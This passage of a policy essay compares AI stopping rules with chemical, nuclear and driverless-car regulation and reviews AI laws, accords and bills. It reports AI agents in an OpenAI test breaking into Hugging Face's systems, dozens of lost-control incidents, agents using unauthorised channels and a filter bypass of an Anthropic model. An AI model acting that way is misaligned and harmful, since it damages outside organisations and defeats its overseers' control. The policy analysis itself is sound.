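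Yet voluntary codes seem to have done much better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001, before anyone outside the companies had to certify compliance. They estimated that joining Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. A different statistical method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents. Voluntary codes may work better on accidents than on pollution because an explosion can destroy the company's own plant and kill its own staff, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. In the race between Northgate and Southmere, a developer was also more willing to stop when it would bear more of the harm itself.

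King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that the industry responded constructively to the study after some resistance. It introduced outside verification and a system for disciplining members that fell short, and he saw early signs that these changes were helping.

Later studies of certification by an outside auditor, which became compulsory for members from 2005, have been less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other companies at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no detectable effect on emissions on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no statistically significant effect on accidents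 at 1,136 facilities. If the earlier estimate for accidents is right, members may already have made the easiest improvements.

The auditors checked that a company had a system for managing its environmental performance, but they did not limit what it could emit. If an auditor checks only whether a company follows its own plan, a company whose plan is too weak can still get a certificate by following it. Outside verification of an AI company's safety framework would have the same limitation unless the auditor could also say that the threshold was too high.

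King and Lenox contrast the chemical programme with one run by the US nuclear power industry. The nuclear industry's association twice gave the government regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The association knew the plants better than the regulator did, but only the regulator could close them. However, the nuclear programme involved fewer companies, and regulation limited competition between them, so cooperating was easier for them than it would be for AI developers.

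### Sending Cruise back a step

Companies have introduced driverless cars much as the iterative view recommends. They tested the cars with a human driver ready to take over, then without one, and then carried passengers. In California they needed a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for each step.

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary (IoT World Today, *Cruise Self-Driving Taxi Operations Suspended in California*). The Cruise car also hit her, then dragged her as it pulled over. She was seriously injured. The California DMV said that Cruise had not disclosed the full details, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*.

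On 24 October, 22 days after the collision, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment with immediate effect. In its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the department said it did so because the cars were not safe for the public and the company had misrepresented information about their safety. The suspension had no end date, and Cruise could apply to get the permits back only after the department was satisfied that the company had met its requirements.

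Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver. The suspension sent the company back to an earlier step, where a person could catch the car's mistakes and engineers could keep learning from them. This answers much of the worry that an outside stop would end learning.

The suspension still followed an injury. San Francisco had earlier asked a second state agency, which shared authority over the cars, to require them to meet safety standards before they expanded in the city, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). After the suspension, the city asked that agency to reverse the expansion. When two agencies can each approve a company's plans, the company needs both approvals only if the law requires them.

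### How far the comparisons reach

The stops in these fields worked best when someone other than the company judged the evidence, could get it without waiting for the company to volunteer it, and knew beforehand what would justify a stop. It also helped that officials could stop part of an activity and that the company could not decide alone when to resume. The FAA had the power to order a stop but lacked much of the information. Responsible Care's later auditors could see inside the companies but checked the wrong thing. For AI, this favours giving the outside body access to internal tests and a rule for ambiguous results, as well as the power to order a stop.

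Drug trials are the best precedent for a stopping rule, but deciding when to stop is easier in a drug trial than it would be in AI. A trial committee can count deaths and compare patients who took the drug with patients who did not. There is no comparison group for the risk that an AI model will help someone make a weapon, and a capable model may recognise that it is being tested, which a drug cannot do. People in a trial have also usually agreed to take part, while most of the people a dangerous AI model might harm have not agreed to the risk.

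Aviation regulators based their detailed standards on more than a century of experience of why aircraft crash. AI has no comparable experience, so anyone who wants governments to regulate it like aviation has to explain what an inspector would check. An air crash is also visible within minutes, and the industry and its regulators could still learn after two crashes, whereas on the first-critical-try view, AI developers and regulators could not wait for a second disaster.

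The evidence from chemicals is mostly about pollution that companies release every day in measurable amounts. Serious AI failures would probably be rarer and more sudden, like explosions. The voluntary programme has its best results on explosions and other accidents, which is a fair point in favour of voluntary commitments. But an AI catastrophe might do most of its damage outside the company, as pollution does.

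Cruise is the closest comparison, because the company was releasing an AI system in steps and a California regulator sent it back to an earlier step. But Cruise was driving on public streets, where anyone could see a collision, and it needed a permit to do so. OpenAI needed no permit for the private test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, so a regulator modelled on California's would have had no permit to suspend.

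## Laws, accords and bills that would bind developers

In December 2026 no American or European law requires a developer to get a permit before it trains an AI model or tests one in private. California, New York and the European Union have instead taken the companies' own safety frameworks and attached penalties to them. Members of the US Congress have proposed stronger powers, and in June the federal government stopped two models under a law written for exports. The four powers lie in different hands under each of these:

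| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Writes the threshold | Judges whether it is crossed | Can penalise or order a stop | Can revise the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | The company | The company | The state can seek fines but not a stop | The company |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The company | The company | The state can seek fines | The company, though a state office can add rules |
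| AI Act, European Union | Enforceable for general-purpose models since August 2026 | The company, under duties set by law | The company, then the European Commission | The Commission can fine a company or have a model restricted | The company, but it cannot change the legal duties |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | The company | The company, with an outside auditor checking its controls | Nobody outside the company | The company |
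| Export control order on Anthropic | Lifted on 30 June 2026 | Nobody | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Department |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, introduced in July 2026 | Congress | The commerce secretary, with licensed assessors | The commerce secretary | Congress |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Draft, reported in October 2026 | Congress | Registered evaluators, the Commerce Department and a judge | A federal judge | Congress |

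### Laws that enforce the company's own text

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) places most of its duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages the risk from models it uses only internally. The act does not specify these thresholds. If the company departs from its framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but the act gives nobody the power to halt a model.

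Before 2026, a company that broke its framework risked little more than criticism. Now it risks a lawsuit, and it can't avoid that risk by not publishing a framework. It also must not make materially misleading statements about whether it is following the framework, except for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith.

The act does very little, however, to stop a company from loosening its framework. A company that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve it. Northgate, the imaginary developer that raised its threshold from 10 to 20 percent after its novices scored 14, would only have had to add an explanation. The wording also leaves unclear whether a change can take effect before it is published. Read literally, the provision might let Northgate change its framework on Monday, release the model on Tuesday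 and publish the change four weeks later. But a prosecutor could reply that the company has to comply with the version it has published, so the old threshold applies until the new one appears.

Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, and the act gave no official the power to object. Anthropic also keeps a separate document to meet its legal duties, so the state might not have been able to enforce the pause commitment even while it existed.

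SB 53 still lets a company restrict how it can later weaken its own framework, though it doesn't require this. The framework must describe how the company revisits and updates it, and the company must follow that process. Suppose Southmere's framework says that any weaker threshold takes effect only 90 days after publication. If Southmere then loosens a threshold overnight, the state can fine it. Southmere could also remove the waiting period, but only after waiting 90 days.

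The million-dollar fine is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company that has to publish a framework, though a court might find many violations. The fine could deter a company from skipping a test to save a week, but it probably wouldn't stop one from releasing a model it expects to earn hundreds of millions of dollars.

SB 53 also requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, the period Anthropic had asked for in 2024, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most kinds of incident count only if somebody is hurt or if a catastrophic risk has materialised, meaning a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody and was not a catastrophe on that scale. It could qualify only as a case of a model deceiving its developer to get around controls,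 and only if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents were in a test designed to elicit hacking rather than deception, so lawyers could dispute whether the break-in was reportable.

The act gives more protection to people inside the companies. A developer may not punish employees responsible for assessing these risks for telling the attorney general about company activities that they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also send the state's emergency services office regular, confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. An official might therefore learn that a model had crossed a threshold before its release, but the act would give the official no power to do anything about the model.

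New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act is often listed beside California's SB 53 as if both were already in force. The official text from the New York State Senate states the central duty in the same words as SB 53, so the company again writes the framework it must follow.

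New York is stricter in other ways. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A new office in the state's financial regulator can make rules, and a research centre at Binghamton University will help it review the companies' frameworks. The office must also recommend changes to the act every year, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. If the office made rules specifying what an adequate framework contains, the companies would start to lose the power to write thresholds, though they might challenge such a rule in court.

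Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent compliance audits. These audits, like the later ones in the chemical industry, would not test whether a company's plan is strict enough.

The European Union goes further than any American state. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. A company that signs the Code writes its own safety framework, including its risk tiers, and sends it and any later changes to the Commission's AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it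 for refusing.

A company can loosen its framework under European law too, but the Commission could still find the new framework inadequate, because the duty to reduce systemic risk comes from the AI Act, which the company cannot change. This seems to be the main difference between a law that enforces a company's promise and one that imposes its own duty.

The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Lawyers can dispute how far this exemption extends when the same company already sells related models. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. A European regulator trying to stop such a test would first have had to show that the exemption did not cover it.

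### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord with President Trump at the White House. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence takes its name from the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Infosecurity Magazine reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

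The companies promised four layers of control. They will monitor their models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor will check it again. An independent board committee will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

These are sensible measures. The second layer should catch failures like OpenAI's failure to run its monitors on its hacking tests, and the promise covers training as well as release. But the auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", a phrase quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also names no common auditor or standard testing method.

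By the definitions used so far, the accord is a voluntary commitment, since each company keeps all four powers. The signatories accepted that this might change, writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. The accord may also be slightly easier to enforce than it looks, because a company that publicly promises an outside audit and never arranges one has arguably misled its customers, and states can sue over that.

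### The June suspension

Three months earlier, the federal government had shown that it could stop a model in an evening. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, with strong filters against use in cyberattacks, and gave selected organisations a less restricted version of the same model, Mythos 5, for defensive work. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, including those it employed. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

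The letter required a licence to export the Anthropic models and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models. The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. According to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), an export control expert said the Commerce Department had never used this power before.

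It is doubtful whether the law reached that far. Someone who sends a prompt from abroad receives an answer but never sees the model's weights, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called the legal backing "novel and uncertain", noting that one of the rules cited concerns military intelligence users from particular countries, whereas the order covered foreigners in general. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) found the framework plausible on its face. But he pointed out that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. One company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

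The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable 5's filters and used the model to find weaknesses in software. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the weakness. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the method made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which had found minor, already known flaws.

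Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including one of its smallest, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 took almost nothing away from an attacker. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and the letter contained no details of the government's concern, so outsiders had little to compare the results with.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also refused more harmless requests. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Lutnick's condition was that the company look for and address security risks in its models, according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic also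 promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards.

In one respect this looks like the loop that the iterative view describes. An outsider found a fault, somebody stopped the model, the developer repaired it, and service resumed, all within three weeks. It also shows that a government can act quickly. But the letter set no threshold, so Anthropic could not have known beforehand that it would cross one. It had tested the safeguards with the government before release and, by one person's account, had received approval. Nobody knew what repair would be enough until officials accepted one.

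Without a standard, it is also hard to tell whether an order is meant as punishment. The administration had already blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein noted reports that the administration had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and that the defence secretary celebrated the order. This doesn't prove a political motive, but a published threshold would have made that suspicion much easier to test.

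Most of the order's critics did not oppose the government's power to block models. Anthropic repeated that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* that the government must be able to block a model in extraordinary situations, but that this decision did not meet the standard of a clear process applied impartially.

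The order affected Anthropic's competitors as well. According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), OpenAI complied later that month with a government request to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners, but cautioned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default". After 12 June, companies had good reason to treat such a request as an order.

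### California against OpenAI

The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the break-in at Hugging Face, which his office called "entirely foreseeable". Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that it was the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks.

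California's lawsuit against OpenAI makes two claims, both under general law rather than SB 53. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about how safely it develops and tests models and by letting its agents into other organisations' systems. The second is that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint cites more than 80 occasions when OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents during testing.

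The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, but it could count far more violations, such as one for every misleading statement. The other remedies Bonta has requested matter more. He wants the court to order OpenAI to test and develop its models safely, and to make the company give up any profits from the practices he objects to. The safety order could cover the private testing that SB 53 cannot stop, which SB 53 allows because it preserves the remedies in existing law.

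OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company also said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Its complaint about being singled out has some merit, since Anthropic has disclosed four cases of its models entering outside systems without permission, and Meta has also disclosed a testing incident. But the fact that rivals do the same is a weak defense of a dangerous practice, and a win for California would also serve as a warning to those rivals.

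No court has ruled on the claims. The suit came 18 weeks after the attack ended on 13 July. By then OpenAI had stopped the tests, paused training twice and resumed. A lawsuit can punish a failure and perhaps prevent the next one, but it is too slow to be a stopping rule. It also depends partly on the company's public statements, so a developer worried about such suits might promise less. That is an argument for laws like SB 53, which require developers to publish something.

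### What Congress has before it

The two most detailed federal proposals would each give someone clear power to stop a model. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced one of them, the FRONTIER Act, in July. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, it would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess AI companies. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development of AI if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for non-compliance.

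Anthropic has shown lawmakers its own draft bill, described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would periodically examine each developer and its models. The developer could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

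The judge could act only if the risk was foreseeable, imminent and large enough to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. SB 53 uses the same figures. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The reported list omits automated AI research, which Amodei's June essay had named as a fourth danger. The draft would bar any other part of government from suspending a model, so officials probably could not repeat the June order without persuading a judge.

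Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it offered more than other leading developers had, but was "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would also override certain state laws, including California's. In June, Anthropic had accepted overriding state laws only if the federal law was strong.

The word "imminent" is a problem in both proposals. In late May 2026, when OpenAI staff first saw agents using an unauthorised channel, nobody could have shown an imminent risk of 50 deaths. The same would have been true of the June alert, and probably of the break-in itself. A regulator with either power would most likely never have used it during these events, although an outside assessor might have noticed that the monitors were off. An order would be just as hard to impose on developers in the grey zone, because the government would have to show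 that the danger was both great and imminent.

In his November essay on pacing, Amodei asks for broader laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. He also wants a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. The wait's advantage over the other powers is that nobody has to prove danger before it applies. A large enough gain in capability would trigger it, and the evaluators could use the time to find out whether the model was dangerous.

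Sacks dismissed the November plan as regulatory capture, meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out newcomers. Some of these measures set much lighter requirements for start-ups, which counts against the charge. SB 53 places its main duties on companies with revenue above $500 million, and the FRONTIER Act would scale its audits to a company's revenue and resources. The charge is stronger for technical standards. If the leading companies write the tests, they may choose ones that they already pass and that are expensive for newcomers, which is a reason to have someone else write or at least approve the standards.

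The AI Kill Switch Act, also introduced in July, would require developers of advanced AI to maintain working methods for shutting down their systems. Without such methods, a developer may be unable to carry out an order to stop. That month, OpenAI found another version of a model running six days after staff had reported that all such work had stopped.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans in September for a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence. They define it as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance, or that is capable enough to dominate people. Of all these proposals, the ban fits the first-critical-try view best, because it would forbid the attempt instead of waiting for evidence of imminent harm. But its threshold is very hard to measure, because models already outperform people at many tasks and do worse at others.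 Whoever decided when a system matched human performance in general would largely control what the ban covered.

Trump has dismissed the calls for a slowdown, and the speaker of the House said in September that AI legislation could not be rushed. Bills that haven't passed by the time the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their supporters would have to reintroduce them.

### A binding rule that can still learn

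The main objection to binding rules was that governments would write the wrong safeguards into law and be slow to correct them. Together, these laws, accords and bills contain most of the provisions a rule would need to avoid this, but none has all of them.

A statute would give an official the power to stop training, internal use or release. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary act directly, which is quick, while Anthropic's draft would require a judge, which protects against abuse. A legislature could combine the two by letting the official order a short stop immediately and requiring a judge's approval to extend it beyond, say, 14 days. If a fault's harm doubles every 10 days, it would grow about 2.6-fold during a 14-day wait for a hearing. If the stop comes before the hearing, a developer stopped by mistake would lose two weeks of business. The June suspension lasted 18 days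 with no hearing required at any point.

The statute would name the dangers and set the maximum risk a developer may pose. It would leave the thresholds and tests to a technical standard that a public body can update without a new law. Part of such a standard already exists in draft. After the June suspension, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to score techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The score depends on how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it.

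If officials and Anthropic had both used that scale in June, they would at least have known what they disagreed about. Anthropic's claim that weaker models could do the same things concerns the first criterion, and anyone could have checked it by running those models. Sacks's claim about a usable weapon mostly concerns the third. A government body such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested Fable 5's safeguards, could adopt the scale, decide what score justifies a stop, and change that threshold as it learned more.

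The standard also needs dates on which someone must review it. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology will assess every year whether the definitions in SB 53 still cover the most advanced models, and New York's office will recommend changes to its own law. Both can only recommend changes, so a legislature still has to act. If the thresholds lapsed when a review was late, developers would gain by stalling. Keeping the old thresholds in force until the body replaces them gives developers a strong reason to promptly supply any good evidence that a threshold is too strict.

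As with the panel suggested for Northgate, a developer could tighten its rules immediately but would need an outsider's consent to loosen them. This works only if people can tell the two kinds of change apart, and companies often make both at the same time. One workable definition is that a change loosens a rule if some result that would have triggered the old version would not trigger the new one. Under this definition, raising Northgate's threshold from 10 to 20 percent loosens the rule, because a score of 14 percent would no longer trigger it.

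Anthropic's May 2026 revision of its threshold for novel weapons tightened it by extending it to less deadly weapons, and loosened it by requiring that a model replace scarce experts. If loosening required an outsider's approval, the first change could have taken effect immediately, but the second would have needed approval. When a developer replaces one test with another, the results may not be comparable, and the simplest answer is to run both until the outsider decides. The outsider should have to give reasons and meet a deadline, so that a developer with a good case does not wait months.

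Among the laws in force, the EU's comes closest to what an iterative view calls for. The Commission can have a model restricted, and the Code of Practice is easier to update than the Act. Companies that sign the Code must show the AI Office any changes to their frameworks, but they don't need its consent to loosen them, and the exemption for research makes it unclear whether the law covers private tests. The FRONTIER Act would apply to development as well as release, though only when a catastrophe is imminent. New York will have an office that can make rules and read the frameworks with expert help, but the state's law relies mainly on fines.

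None of the laws passed so far requires an outsider's consent before a company loosens its own threshold. This may be the easiest requirement to add. SB 53 already makes a company publish and justify every material change, so California would only have to add that a loosening cannot take effect until a named body accepts the justification. The state's emergency services office, which receives the incident reports, is not an obvious choice for that job. New York's new office would be better placed.
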